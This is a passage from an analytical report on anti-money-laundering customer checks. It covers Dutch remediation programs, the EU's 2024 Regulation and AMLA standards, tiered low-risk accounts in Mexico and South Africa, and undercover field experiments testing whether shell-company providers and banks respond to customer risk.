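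The argument that fear led banks to check customers excessively rests partly on what DNB told the Algemene Rekenkamer. DNB named three causes of the excessive checks: settlements and fines, together with its own strict demands, had made banks avoid risk; banks had outdated computer systems and uneven expertise; and they had responded to the law's open standards with very detailed internal instructions. The auditors did not test these explanations. DNB's admission about its own role is somewhat credible because it is unflattering, but the other two causes put much of the responsibility on the banks.

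DNB's inspections also pushed banks towards more checks. Among 31 examinations and assessments from 2020 to 2024, the auditors found only one in which DNB mentioned unnecessary checks, although it had announced in 2022 that it would pay attention to them. DNB's 2025 survey of five banks found that the banks' internal reviewers also looked harder for customers whose risk rating was too low than for those whose rating was too high, so the safest choice for an analyst was to give a higher rating. For instance, an analyst might raise a restaurant's rating because it takes cash, though most restaurants do.

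The evidence is clearer for effects of the remediation programs than for effects of the fines themselves. One large bank's reports to the intelligence unit got considerably worse in a week when it filed unusually many, because staff used standard phrases without explaining the case. The auditors saw signs that such peaks came from deadlines agreed with DNB. They also traced the growth in unfinished account applications to remediation at particular banks. Six of the eight banks they studied had been in a program, and most programs running in 2020 were still unfinished at the end of 2024. DNB's internal documents show that it had set demands that were hard to meet and had not known in advance how banks were supposed to satisfy the open standards.

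The finance minister defended the programs in answers to the Tweede Kamer (2026), saying banks needed them as a basis for a risk-based approach. That is reasonable for a bank that didn't know its customers, but a program that is years late and still requires a complete file on everyone is harder to defend.

From 2018 DNB could also impose much higher fines, in some cases up to 20 percent of a firm's net turnover, so banks would have had more to fear even if ING had never settled. Nobody has compared the banks in remediation with similar banks that were not. Researchers could also study whether a bank eases its checks on low-risk customers after its remediation program ends, but only two of the banks in the audit had finished. One had done so recently, and DNB had not examined the other since.

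## The European Union's return to detailed common rules

The open standards that troubled Dutch banks came from EU directives, which tell each member state what its law must achieve but leave the wording to its parliament. From July 10, 2027, a regulation that binds firms directly will replace much of this national law. It specifies which facts a firm must collect about a customer and how often the firm must update them. The Union has changed direction before. In 2005 it listed the customers who qualified for simplified checks, and in 2015 it told firms to decide which customers qualified.

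### From exempt categories to lower-risk customers

The European Union's *Directive 2005/60/EC* (2005) required firms to identify customers and their owners, establish the purpose of the relationship, and monitor it. It exempted banks from applying these checks to other banks covered by the Directive, or to banks outside the EU with equivalent rules and supervision. Member states could extend the exemption to listed companies, domestic public authorities, and products such as life insurance with an annual premium of no more than €1,000. The exemption did not apply if the bank suspected laundering.

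To use the exemption, a bank needed only enough information to establish that the customer qualified. For a listed brewery, that might be a printout from the stock exchange's website. The bank did not have to assess whether the brewery was likely to launder money, because the legislators had already made that assessment. A florist was not in any exempt category. The bank could check her less thoroughly than a scrap-gold dealer, but it had to be able to show its supervisor that the extent of its checks suited the risk.

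The European Union's *Fourth Money Laundering Directive* (2015) ended most of the automatic exemptions. A stock exchange listing became one of several factors in an annex that indicated potentially lower risk. Before using simplified checks, a bank had to confirm that the particular relationship or transaction presented a lower risk, and it still had to monitor the account closely enough to notice unusual payments.

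What a bank had to show an inspector therefore changed. In 2005, if an inspector challenged a bank about the brewery, the bank had to prove that the brewery was listed, which the inspector could also look up. After 2015 the bank had to defend a judgment, and the inspector could object that the brewery sold mostly for cash through a subsidiary in a corrupt country. In principle the florist could now qualify for simplified checks, as any customer could, but her bank had to make the case for florists itself, and an inspector might not accept it.

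The old exemptions were easy to apply but easy to abuse. A launderer who gained control of a listed company also gained its exemption. The exemption would have ended if the bank suspected laundering, but a bank that had made no checks was unlikely to suspect anything. FATF also objected to complete exemptions because, in its view, simplified due diligence meant carrying out every part of the checks in less detail.

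### One exemption in 28 countries

In theory, a fixed category should lead to the same treatment everywhere. The European Banking Authority (EBA) and its counterparts for securities markets (ESMA) and insurance (EIOPA) tested this by sending national supervisors a questionnaire about a simple case, in which the customer is itself a bank or other financial firm. Their *Report on the legal and regulatory provisions and supervisory expectations* (2012) covers answers from 26 member states and two other countries in the European Economic Area.

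| Check still required for an exempt customer | Member states |
|---|---|
| Ongoing monitoring | 19 |
| Identifying the customer | 14 |
| Asking about the purpose of the relationship | 6 |
| Verifying the customer's identity | 5 |
| None of the checks | 4 |

These counts are approximate, because a table in the same report gives slightly higher figures for some of them. Even so, a bank with branches in several countries could have to carry out anything from most of the ordinary checks to none, depending on the country, for the same customer under the same Directive.

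The trouble arose partly because the Directive required "sufficient information" to show that a customer qualified but did not define "sufficient". Countries also disagreed about the limits of the exemption. One member state allowed it even where there were signs of high risk, though most did not. Some countries put a list of equivalent foreign jurisdictions into law and gave banks little or no room to disagree, while others left each bank to assess foreign regimes for itself.

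The EBA, ESMA and EIOPA saw drawbacks in letting banks judge another country's supervision, because a bank might lack the skill or have a business reason to be generous. They also saw drawbacks in a legal list, which could fall out of date and might discourage banks from looking closely at individual customers from the countries on it.

This evidence is narrow because it covers one type of customer and records what supervisors reported about their laws and expectations, not how their inspectors judged actual files. But the disagreements arose under one of the most rule-like parts of the Directive. Two supervisors who agreed about risk could still reach different results because their parliaments had written the same article into law differently. The 2015 risk factors could not fix this, and they gave supervisors more to disagree about.

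The legislators later identified the same cause as the survey. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) says the main problems with the 2015 rules for firms were that they did not apply directly and that member states took a fragmented approach to them. International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026), a magazine article, adds that the fragmentation left gaps in supervision that criminals could exploit. The preamble is weaker evidence than the survey because legislators wrote it to justify the new law.

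### What the Regulation fixes

Customer due diligence had four parts in 2005 and has nine under the 2024 Regulation, including checks for sanctions and for politically exposed persons. The Regulation also lowers the threshold for full checks on a one-off transaction from €15,000 to €10,000, and requires firms to identify most people who pay €3,000 or more in cash.

The biggest change is the list of facts that firms must obtain to identify an ordinary customer. For a person, the list contains:

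- all names and surnames;
- the place and full date of birth;
- every nationality, and a national identification number if there is one;
- the usual place of residence, and a tax number where available.

For a company, the firm needs the legal form and name, the registered address, the main place of business if different, and the country where the company was created. It also needs the names of the company's legal representatives and of any nominees, meaning people who hold shares or a directorship on someone else's behalf. If the company has registration and tax numbers, the firm collects those too.

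The tile importer's director would have to give her place of birth and nationality as well as her name and date of birth. The bank would probably still not identify her uncle as an owner, because he holds 20 percent and the Regulation sets the ownership threshold at 25 percent or more. The 2015 Directive had set it at more than 25 percent. He would count as an owner if he controlled the company in some other way, or if the European Commission used its power to set a lower threshold for riskier kinds of company. Either way, the bank must understand the company's ownership structure, so it could not ignore the Cypriot holding company.

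The bank must also check what the director says about ownership against a central register. It must report any discrepancy to the register within 14 days, but if the risk is not high, it can settle typing errors and outdated entries with the customer instead.

Earlier directives told firms to keep their information up to date but set no interval. Under the Regulation, a firm must update a higher-risk customer's file at least once a year and everyone else's at least every five years. A fixed limit of this kind determines a good deal of a bank's work. If a bank has N customers and rates a share h of them as higher-risk, the minimum number of updates per year, spread evenly, is

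h × N + (1 − h) × N / 5.

A hypothetical bank with 1 million customers, 2 percent of them higher-risk, would have to make 20,000 updates for the higher-risk group and 196,000 for the rest. About nine in ten updates would concern customers the bank does not consider higher-risk. An update does not always require a questionnaire, since a bank can confirm some facts from registers, but a person or system has to carry it out for every customer.

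Under these intervals, moving a customer into the higher-risk group also multiplies the minimum number of updates by five. If a Dutch analyst rates a restaurant too high because that feels safest, the analyst's manager now has a reason to object. But the manager has the same reason to object when the high rating is correct. In 2011, the FSA found that some British banks had scored customers low to avoid extra work.

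### What the Regulation leaves to judgment

A firm still decides how far to take each check, based on an individual analysis of the customer and the business. It asks about the source and destination of funds "where necessary" and takes "reasonable measures" to verify who the owners are. If it finds the risk to be lower, it may use simplified checks, which do not require the full list of identity data. But under the Regulation, the EU's new supervisor must set minimum requirements for those customers too.

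A firm can hire a contractor to collect documents, but the firm itself must decide the customer's risk profile and whether to accept the customer.

The Commission will take over some judgments about countries from firms. It will designate high-risk countries outside the Union, and firms must apply enhanced checks to customers from them. It will also identify countries with less serious weaknesses, starting from FATF's longer list, and choose which enhanced measures firms must apply to customers from each. By contrast, Britain stopped requiring enhanced checks for countries on that longer list in June 2026.

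The Regulation also requires that a bank record its reasons if it turns the tile importer away because it could not complete its checks. Refusing her would still be cheaper than monitoring her for ten years, but an inspector could ask to see the record.

The duty that caused banks the most trouble remains alongside the new detailed rules. In 2005 a firm had to be able to demonstrate that its checks were appropriate to the risk. In 2024 legislators kept that duty almost unchanged and added the words "at all times". A European bank can therefore fail an inspection because a customer's birthplace is missing from a file, or because it misjudged the customer despite having a complete file.

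### AMLA and its technical standards

The new supervisor, the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) in Frankfurt, took over the EBA's work in this field on December 31, 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. AMLA will supervise some financial institutions directly, and the draft standards that Mondaq describes include a method for selecting which ones. It also supports national financial intelligence units and issues standards and guidelines for firms and supervisors. The technical standards are legally binding but cannot amend the Regulation, according to another law firm, Loyens & Loeff.

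The EBA and then AMLA drafted the standard on customer due diligence, according to AMLA's final report, *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026). The Commission asked the EBA for a draft in March 2024, before AMLA was ready to work. The EBA consulted, received 170 written responses, amended its text and delivered it on October 30, 2025. AMLA revised that draft, mainly to make it suit firms outside finance, and consulted again from February 9 to May 8, 2026. It received 325 responses, and more than 1,600 people attended a hearing. AMLA completed the final draft on September 30.

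*The End of the Onboarding Snapshot* (Díaz Santos, 2026) describes the main provisions of the standards, which fix both the format and the content of identity data. For customers who apply remotely, electronic identification becomes the normal method of verification. The tile importer's bank could use another method only by justifying why it could not verify her electronically. Firms must recheck "without delay" whether a customer is politically exposed when the customer's information changes. They must also screen each customer against sanctions lists when the customer joins, when the lists or the customer's data change, and regularly in between.

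Díaz Santos concludes that checks are becoming continuous, triggered by changes in the customer's circumstances instead of set dates. This emphasis is unsurprising, since Díaz Santos works for ThetaRay, which sells software for continuous checks. The conclusion is only partly right, because the Regulation requires firms to act on relevant changes but also keeps the one-year and five-year limits.

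AMLA's February draft, *Article 23 Customer identification data updates in low-risk situations* (2026), allowed a firm to update low-risk customers' identification data less often as long as it monitored the relationship for relevant changes. The firm still had to update the data at least every five years, the Regulation's limit for any customer.

The standards are not yet law because the Commission still has to adopt them. AMLA announced on October 1, 2026, that it had sent them to the Commission, nearly three months after the deadline in the Regulation. AMLA proposes that they apply six months after they enter into force. Unless they enter into force by January 10, 2027, the Regulation will start to apply before the standards do. Banks would then have to obtain the data the Regulation lists without binding details on how to verify remote customers or what minimum requirements apply to low-risk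 ones.

### Consistency or a longer checklist

Kaplow's comparison of costs supports detailed common rules here. Under the directives, 27 legislatures and a larger number of supervisors each had to decide what the same duty meant, and a bank operating in nine countries had to learn nine interpretations. AMLA can settle a question once for every account in the Union, which helps small firms most. Supervisors can also compare banks in different countries more fairly if all the banks hold the same facts in the same format.

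This argument is strongest for identification, where cases are frequent and similar, and much weaker for judging whether a customer's business makes sense. No common list can settle that question, and supervisors in Madrid and Helsinki may still disagree about what is "appropriate". AMLA can reduce such disagreements through its guidelines, its direct supervision and its dealings with national authorities, but it does not yet have a record on which to judge it.

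Critics of the new detailed rules can point to the FSA's early fines for missing proof of identity. Inspectors can find blank fields more quickly than bad judgments, so an inspector with two days to review 60 files may well look for the blanks. Completed fields can also be uninformative, as British banks found with wire transfers sent on behalf of "one of our customers".

A firm has to give more explanation when it wants to do less. It needs a reason to treat a customer as low-risk, and another to verify a remote applicant without electronic identification. FATF's 2012 standard had the same effect. The EU adopted the Regulation nine months before FATF's 2025 revision, and the Regulation's wording is only that firms "may" use simplified checks.

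The banks' objections in the consultation were more practical. In *EBF feedback on AMLA Draft Regulatory Technical Standard on Customer Due Diligence* (2026), the European Banking Federation asked for greater flexibility in identifying and verifying customers. It wanted banks not to have to re-verify customers whose identity they had already properly established, and it asked for a "pragmatic approach" to places of birth and multiple nationalities. Banks have an interest in reducing these checks because they pay for them, but millions of existing customers opened accounts before banks needed to know all their nationalities, and most of these customers pose little risk.

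Accountancy Europe's *AMLA consultation* (2026) objected instead that the draft still concentrated on transactions, which suits a bank better than an accountant who prepares a client's annual accounts and never handles the client's money.

AMLA responded by promising to simplify. It said it had avoided repeating the Regulation, kept options for firms to choose from, and changed the EBA's text only where it had a good reason. It called the result flexible enough for firms inside and outside finance. The standards still take up about 24 pages, on top of the Regulation. The 325 responses did not produce a different design, and AMLA said that it "did not identify a need for major adjustments" to the earlier draft, as Díaz Santos reports.

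The banks got some of what they wanted on existing customers. According to Mondaq, AMLA said at the March hearing that it did not expect firms to bring every old file up to the new standard by July 2027. It said they should start with high-risk customers and update the rest within the applicable time limit, which is less demanding than the Dutch remediation programs.

AMLA had less discretion over places of birth and nationalities, because the Regulation itself lists both and a technical standard cannot remove them. One reason to keep them is that a birthplace can distinguish a customer from a sanctioned person with the same name and date of birth. AMLA could define what counts as a place of birth or specify which documents prove it, but exempting ordinary customers would require the European Parliament and the member states to amend the Regulation.

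## Accounts with lighter checks below a fixed limit

A government that sets tiers of checks itself can base them on something banks already measure. In 2011, Mexico based them on the amount paid into an account each month, and some proposals for compute providers would base them on training compute. South Africa had a similar arrangement from 2002 but abolished it in 2017 and told firms to assess the risk themselves.

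### Mexico's four account levels

From 2009, Mexican banks could open low-risk accounts by recording a customer's details, without copying any documents. The customer still had to appear in person before the bank or one of its agents, and many rural areas had neither. The finance ministry (Secretaría de Hacienda y Crédito Público) dealt with this in its *Resolución que reforma, deroga y adiciona las Disposiciones de carácter general* (2011), which matched identity requirements to new account levels. Account caps are set in investment units, whose value in pesos follows inflation.

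| Level | Monthly cap on deposits | What the bank records | Opening and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 units per account, with a balance of at most 1,000 | Nothing about the holder's identity | Individuals only; card payments in shops and cash machines, no transfers by phone or internet |
| 2 | 3,000 units per customer | Name, date of birth and address | Individuals only; can be opened remotely and linked to a phone |
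| 3 | 10,000 units per customer | All the usual identity data, but no copies of documents | Individuals and companies; the customer must show identification |
| 4 | None | The usual data and copies of documents | Any customer |

The newspaper El Cronista has put the level 2 cap at about 24,100 pesos and the level 3 cap at about 80,400. At the same rate, the level 1 cap is about 6,000 pesos. The tile importer, who sends €40,000 a month abroad, would need a level 4 account. A florist's company could use level 3 if its monthly takings stayed under the level 3 cap.

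Someone who opens a level 2 account remotely also gives their gender and state of birth. The bank checks all the answers against the national population register except the address, which it accepts without verification. Level 1 accounts are explicitly exempt from the ban on anonymous accounts. According to CGAP, a bank that suspects misuse of a level 1 account must freeze it until the holder provides identification.

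According to CGAP, the authorities set each cap just above the average monthly income of households in one of the poorer segments of the population, so that ordinary customers would seldom reach it. The caps therefore reflect customers' needs rather than an estimate of how much a launderer could usefully move.

A bank can use the lighter checks only while deposits stay within the cap. A customer who expects to receive more must move up a level and supply the missing information. A bank sets its own maximum for other products it considers low-risk, and must complete the full file if a customer exceeds it. The banking commission can order the bank to change that maximum.

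The ministry forecast that remote opening would cut banks' operating costs considerably and bring in more customers. CGAP's *Mexico's Tiered KYC* observes that simplified accounts have done better in countries where people can open them remotely with identification they already have, and where banks are allowed to charge for transactions. Nobody appears to have compared laundering through the Mexican levels with laundering through ordinary accounts, or measured how much the levels saved.

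### South Africa's Exemption 17

South African banks had to verify every customer's home address, which many people in rural areas and informal settlements could not prove. In 2002 the finance minister used Exemption 17 to lift only that requirement for accounts within certain limits. *Money laundering and terror financing risk management of low risk financial products* (Louis de Koker, 2008) describes how the first version of the exemption failed and the second succeeded.

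The first version was too strict for customers. An account lost the exemption if nobody used it for 180 days, which was unrealistic for contract workers without a regular income. It also could not send money abroad, yet most new products for poorer customers came with international debit cards. But the limits were generous to launderers. A customer could deposit R20,000 on one day of the month and R5,000 on each of the others. In a 30-day month that comes to

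R20,000 + 29 × R5,000 = R165,000.

In 2004 the minister replaced these limits with R5,000 a day and R25,000 a month on withdrawals and payments, and kept a R25,000 cap on the balance. He also dropped the 180-day condition and permitted some card use in neighboring countries. The new version allowed less than a sixth as much money per month but was much easier for banks to use. Four large banks and the Postbank used it to launch a basic account called Mzansi. In a 2007 survey, 10 percent of South African adults, more than 3 million people, said they had one, and 64 percent of users said it was their first bank account.

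If the balance went above R25,000, the bank had to block all withdrawals and payments until it had completed the normal checks. This could freeze an honest customer's money as well as a launderer's. For example, a farm worker with R20,000 in savings who received an R8,000 insurance payment could not withdraw or spend any of her money until she proved her address. She may have chosen this account because she could not prove it.

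De Koker investigated misuse after police and regulators complained that criminals were exploiting the accounts. Between November 2007 and April 2008 he interviewed bank staff and law enforcement officials. The banks said they detected proportionally fewer crimes in these accounts than in standard ones, and that the sums were much smaller. The police were more worried at first, but some used "Mzansi" to mean any product aimed at poorer customers, and a handful of cases had shaped their view. When they discussed those cases in detail, they generally came to agree with the banks.

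This evidence is reassuring but thin. Many banks did not keep separate crime figures for the exempt accounts, so the comparison relies on recollection and covers only the crimes that somebody noticed. Laundering can go unnoticed because it earns the bank fees and may leave no victim to complain. There is still good reason to believe the general finding, because a criminal who can obtain a false identity document can usually obtain a false proof of address too, so the address check that the exemption removed had stopped many poor customers but few criminals.

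Most of the abuse that banks found involved splitting money across accounts. A criminal would pay a stolen cheque into one account, spread the money over several others, and empty them at cash machines before the bank noticed. Some criminals paid unemployed people to open accounts and hand over the cards. Investigators told de Koker that the daily withdrawal limit mattered most, because these thieves had little time. He suggested a daily cash machine limit of around R800, which he thought would inconvenience few poor customers.

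Not every bank simplified its checks under the exemption. Cenfri's *Conservative compliance behaviour in South Africa* (2011) introduces a study of why banks responded differently, and De Koker and Casanovas (2024) summarize its results in *‘De-Risking’, De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services*. The study drew on interviews with banks' compliance officers and two workshops. Some officers feared that lighter checks would expose the bank to identity fraud or leave it with too little information to sell customers other products. At some banks, changing the enrollment forms and computer systems would have been expensive. Other banks expected South Africa to tighten its law to match FATF's standards, and did not want to build a process around an exemption that might not last.

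These banks were cautious even though a written rule specified exactly which checks they could leave out, so vague standards cannot be the only cause of excessive checking. The concession did later disappear, as some officers had expected.

### Low value and low risk

People often call capped accounts low-risk, and de Koker distinguishes two reasons for using that label. The first is that a product is hard to launder money through at all. For example, a criminal could put money into a pension policy that the holder cannot cash in or borrow against, but could not easily get it out. The second is that only a limited amount can pass through the product. The second reason applies to capped accounts, which are otherwise as easy to launder through as any other account.

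"Low risk" can mean that the authorities tolerate small-scale laundering because nobody can afford to stop it, that it does less damage, or that the police have more urgent work. It can also mean that large launderers will go elsewhere. De Koker thinks this last belief is probably right in many cases, but it is hard to prove and does not apply to criminals who are patient or have only a little money to launder. The label fits terrorist financing worst, because an attack may cost very little.

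He concludes that value is too crude to be the only test and should be considered alongside who the customer is and what the transaction involves. The South African exemption partly did this by covering only individual residents and mostly domestic payments. Mexico also considers where the money comes from. A level 2 account can receive another 6,000 units a month, on top of the ordinary 3,000, if the bank knows the extra money comes from a government support program.

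De Koker also recommends asking customers about their source of income and how they expect to use the account, even if the bank does not verify the answers. Asking is cheaper than collecting documents. Exempt accounts were open to both rich and poor customers, and most banks collected too little information to tell them apart. A wealthy customer might want a Mzansi account because it was cheap or because it came with fewer checks.

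### What replaced the exemption

Finance minister Malusi Gigaba withdrew the exemptions in 2017. SAnews' *Finance Minister amends money laundering regulations* (2017) reports that the change took effect on October 2, along with parts of an amendment to the Financial Intelligence Centre Act. Each firm now had to write its own program for assessing and managing risk, and could simplify its checks where it judged the risk low. Supervisors began enforcing the new duties in April 2019.

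Cenfri's *Secure in Exclusion*, written while the amendment was still a bill, argued that FATF did not require South Africa to remove Exemption 17, and criticised the bill for having no clear plan for the millions of people who had opened accounts under the exemption. The first argument was sound, since FATF lets countries designate lower-risk categories themselves.

Firms now needed evidence that their low-value products were low-risk, which they had not needed under the exemption. FinMark Trust (2019), an organization that promotes access to finance, commissioned a pilot project and an analysis of the risks in remittances and low-value accounts. Unlike the exemption, the analysis's conclusions were not binding on supervisors.

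FinMark Trust's *Assessing the impact of the shift to a risk-based approach to AML/CTF* (2021) draws on interviews with firms and regulators. Large banks said their appetite for risk had not changed because they were already following international practice. They also said lighter requirements had helped them serve more low-risk domestic customers. Regulators suspected large firms of dropping riskier customers, but the firms did not admit to this.

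Companies that send money abroad for migrant workers made more use of the new freedom, and many set up tiers, typically three. Customers sending the smallest sums show a passport or identity card, or sometimes only pass a voice or live-image check. In the middle tier, customers also prove their income, and the limit is usually a multiple of it. The top tier requires proof of address too. The middle tier is better designed than a flat cap in one respect, because sending R10,000 a month is more unusual for a cleaner than for an engineer.

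Banks have kept capped accounts as well. In *An Analysis of the Impact of the Risk-Based Approach*, Mavhuru and Chitimira (2025) cite a basic First National Bank account with a maximum balance of R14,000. They criticize such limits as too low and as a relic of the rules-based approach. Even before adjusting for inflation, R14,000 is well below the R25,000 that the government allowed in 2004, although the bank may have had commercial reasons for the lower limit.

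Mavhuru and Chitimira nevertheless credit the 2017 change with helping more people into the banking system. The share of South Africans with an account rose from 69 percent in 2017 to 85 percent in 2021, after rising only 1 percentage point in the previous three years. The timing is consistent with their claim, but new digital banks opened in the same period, and one of them, TymeBank, had 8.5 million customers by January 2024. Mavhuru and Chitimira argue that the new approach made it possible to open accounts remotely, but the central bank had allowed this for some phone-based accounts since 2006, with a limit of R1,000 a day. No study has separated the effect of the law from that of the new banks. The Mzansi account had also spread quickly under the fixed exemption.

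### Setting the limit and keeping it current

A limit set by the government spares banks from analysing the risk themselves, but the rules may not suit the customers they are meant for. This happened with the first version of Exemption 17, even though the banking industry had helped to draft it. The second version drew on surveys of what poor people needed from a bank.

Limits also become outdated. South Africa's were in rand, and at 6 percent inflation a fixed sum loses half its value in about 12 years. Mexico sets its limits in investment units, which rise with inflation, but someone still has to review the level as criminals change their behavior. De Koker recommends that regulators track abuse of capped accounts and compare it with abuse of standard ones, so that a few alarming cases do not lead to excessive controls.

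Sharing responsibility makes changes slower. After Mexico's central bank temporarily raised the level 2 cap in 2020, the finance ministry had to amend its own regulations to match. It did so in the *Resolución que reforma y adiciona las Disposiciones de carácter general* (Secretaría de Hacienda y Crédito Público, 2020).

### Adding accounts together

A cap on each account does little if one person can open many. South Africa allowed one exempt account per customer at each bank, but banks did not normally tell each other who held them. If a launderer wants to move an amount A each month, the cap is c, and each recruit can open an account at n banks, the number of recruits needed is

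A / (c × n).

A launderer with R1 million a month to move and a cap of R25,000 per account needs 8 people if each opens a Mzansi account at all five institutions that offered them. If the cap applied to each person's accounts combined, the launderer would need 40 people. Recruiting 40 people is more expensive, and any of them might talk.

Enforcing a combined cap requires banks to share information. De Koker mentions that customers could declare their other accounts, which is cheap but relies on honesty, or that the country could build a central database of account holders, which raises questions of privacy, security and cost. Mexico's caps for levels 2 and 3 apply to the customer, so a bank can at least add up the accounts a customer holds with it. At level 1, the bank does not know who owns the accounts, so the cap has to apply to each one separately.

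Some South African banks could not even enforce the limits on a single account because their systems did not track them. De Koker heard that organized criminals knew which banks these were and targeted them.

### Protection for a bank that follows the tier

Exemption 17 excused banks from verifying a customer's address, but a bank that complied fully with it could still be blamed, and lose in court, if the customer turned out to be a criminal. Banks still had to ask for more information if a customer seemed particularly high-risk. South African courts had also held that a bank must take reasonable care when it opens an account, and the owner of a stolen cheque could sue a bank that had been careless.

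Mexico's ministry gave banks somewhat more protection. Under its regulations, accounts within the caps "serán consideradas de bajo Riesgo" (will be considered low-risk). An inspector therefore cannot fault a bank merely for classifying a level 2 account as low-risk, whereas a South African inspector now could. But the bank must still monitor level 2 accounts and remains responsible for the identity checks its agents carry out.

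Full immunity for capped accounts would give banks less reason to notice suspicious behaviour, such as one person bringing in ten strangers to open accounts on the same afternoon. De Koker found that bank employees were already less alert when opening exempt accounts because their training had taught them to concentrate on riskier products. A narrower protection would cover the decision to use the lighter checks but not a failure to act on warning signs. Supervisors would then have to judge only whether the bank ignored something suspicious, not whether it should have asked for a utility bill.

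## Field experiments on whether firms respond to a customer's risk

A supervisor cannot easily tell from a firm's files whether its staff react to warning signs. The files mostly leave out would-be customers whom the firm ignored or turned away. Risky customers also tend to differ from safe ones in size, trade and the fees they pay, so a difference in how the firm checks them may have nothing to do with risk. The firm also assigns the risk ratings itself, and one British bank changed many of its ratings a month before the FSA's inspectors arrived.

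Interviews have a different weakness, because firms know which answer will sound right. In *External validity in parallel global field and survey experiments on anonymous incorporation*, Findley, Laney and colleagues (2017) sent undercover requests to nearly 4,000 firms that set up companies, then surveyed the same firms openly. The results differed in ways that fit two familiar problems with surveys: the firms that agree to take part are unusual, and people describe themselves as better behaved than they are.

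A randomized experiment avoids much of this. Researchers write to firms as customers, vary the risk described in the email, and let chance decide which firm gets which version. With enough firms, careful and careless ones will be spread about evenly across the versions. The effect of the risky profile on, say, refusals is then

p(risky) − p(ordinary),

where each p is the share of emails that met with a refusal. Apart from chance variation, only the profile can explain the difference.

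### Thousands of requests for a shell company

A shell company has no real business but can hold bank accounts and property. Most shell companies are lawful, but they help launderers when nobody can trace the owner. The firms that sell them, called corporate service providers, are often the only ones able to ask who the owner is.

The political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, report on 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these providers in 182 countries, sent around 2011. They also published the findings as a book in 2014. They found the providers mainly through Google and wrote to them as 21 invented consultants. Three of the customer profiles matter most here:

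- Ordinary: a consultant from one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Sweden or New Zealand.
- Corruption risk: a consultant on government procurement from one of eight countries with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan.
- Terrorism risk: a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities.

All the customers wanted to pay less tax, limit their liability and keep the matter confidential, and all asked which identity documents the provider needed. Even the ordinary customer therefore gave providers some reason to be cautious, so the contrast between profiles was weaker than it could have been.

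Two people independently classified each reply, and a senior researcher settled disagreements. As Findley and colleagues interpreted the international standard, a provider complied fully only if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo identity document. The table gives the results for the international sample, which includes only 63 of the American providers.

| Response, as a share of emails | Ordinary | Corruption risk | Terrorism risk |
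|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 44.9% | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| Refusal | 11.1% | 8.4% | 10.1% |
| Certified photo identity document required | 18.9% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| Weaker identification required | 16.5% | 14.0% | 11.1% |
| Company offered with no identification | 8.7% | 8.9% | 5.4% |
| Number of emails | 1,118 | 429 | 425 |

Findley and colleagues use the "no identification" row to calculate the average number of providers a customer would have to approach to get an untraceable company (1 divided by the share). The average was 11.5 for the ordinary customer, a Swede, 11.3 for the corruption risk, who looked like a corrupt official's middleman, and 18.5 for the terrorism risk.

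The researchers call providers "remarkably insensitive" to risk, which is a little too strong. Corruption profiles got about a sixth fewer replies, and terrorism profiles about a quarter fewer. The researchers assigned the emails at random, so the profiles must have caused most of that drop.

The providers that replied asked for much the same documents from each type of customer. Certified identification was a condition in 34 percent of replies to the ordinary customer, 33 percent to the corruption-risk customer and 37 percent to the terrorism-risk customer. Findley and colleagues say that providers who answered the corruption-risk customer were less likely to require it, but nearly all of the fall in the table comes from providers that did not reply. Comparing only the replies can mislead, though, because if the careful providers ignored the risky emails, those that replied were a laxer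 group than usual.

American providers, studied in a separate sample, replied less often and were less careful. They ignored 77 percent of the emails, and 41.5 percent of those that replied asked for no identification. Only ten asked for certified documents. The corruption risk again made little difference to the share of emails that brought an offer without identification, which was 10.1 percent, compared with 11.1 percent for the ordinary customer. The terrorism risk roughly halved that share.

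### Rich countries and tax havens

In this experiment, untraceable companies were harder to get in tax havens than elsewhere, though governments of rich countries have long accused tax havens of selling secrecy. A customer had to approach about 25 providers in tax havens to get one, compared with about 12 in developing countries and 8 in developed countries. Providers in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never offered one.

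Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, looked more closely at 1,639 providers in 176 countries, using only customers from the eight rich countries. Providers in havens required certified identification in 36.5 percent of approaches, compared with about 13 percent in OECD countries and just under 10 percent in developing countries. Providers in developing countries therefore did worse than those in OECD countries on this measure, although they less often offered a company with no identification at all. They also ignored more emails, which lowers both figures.

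Allred and colleagues suggest that havens did well because they are small, depend on this business, and had faced heavy foreign pressure. Several countries that regulate these providers had nearly perfect records in the first study, while the United States and many others did not license them. This comparison was not randomized, so something else about the havens could explain part of the gap.

FATF's grades for national laws did little to predict these results. Allred and colleagues found that the grades on customer checks explained almost none of the variation in what firms did, and the grades on company ownership explained less than 4 percent.

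The three political scientists repeated their shell-company experiment in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 emails, and providers again responded little to a customer's risk. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that offers without identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent of all emails, demands for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent, and refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 percent. These figures include American providers in both rounds. The second list of providers came from a more thorough search, and some firms had closed in the meantime, so the figures are poor evidence that compliance declined. They are better evidence that it did not improve much, after a decade in which many governments had tightened their rules on company ownership.

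### More than 15,000 emails to banks

Company agents are often tiny and unregulated, so the same researchers then studied banks (Findley, Nielson and Sharman 2021, *Behavioral Institutionalism*). Lying to a bank in writing can be a crime, so this time they used real companies, which they registered in several countries with one of the researchers as the true owner. They emailed about 5,000 banks on the SWIFT payment network three times each, at least three months apart. The emails requested an account that could send and receive international transfers, and asked what it would cost, how long it would take and which documents were required.

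The ordinary companies came from Australia and New Zealand. Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh represented corruption risk, Pakistan represented terrorist financing, and the British Virgin Islands and Seychelles represented offshore secrecy. Other companies were British or American. Half the emails included extra sentences. Some reminded the bank of the rules or possible penalties, and others said that the owner would not reveal his identity. The researchers also varied the stated value of the company's business, from $500,000 to $30 million, to see whether banks would take more trouble, or more risk, for a richer customer.

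Banks answered 3,532 of the 15,563 emails, or 22.7 percent. The researchers sorted the answers into refusals, offers that required proof of the owner's identity, and offers that did not.

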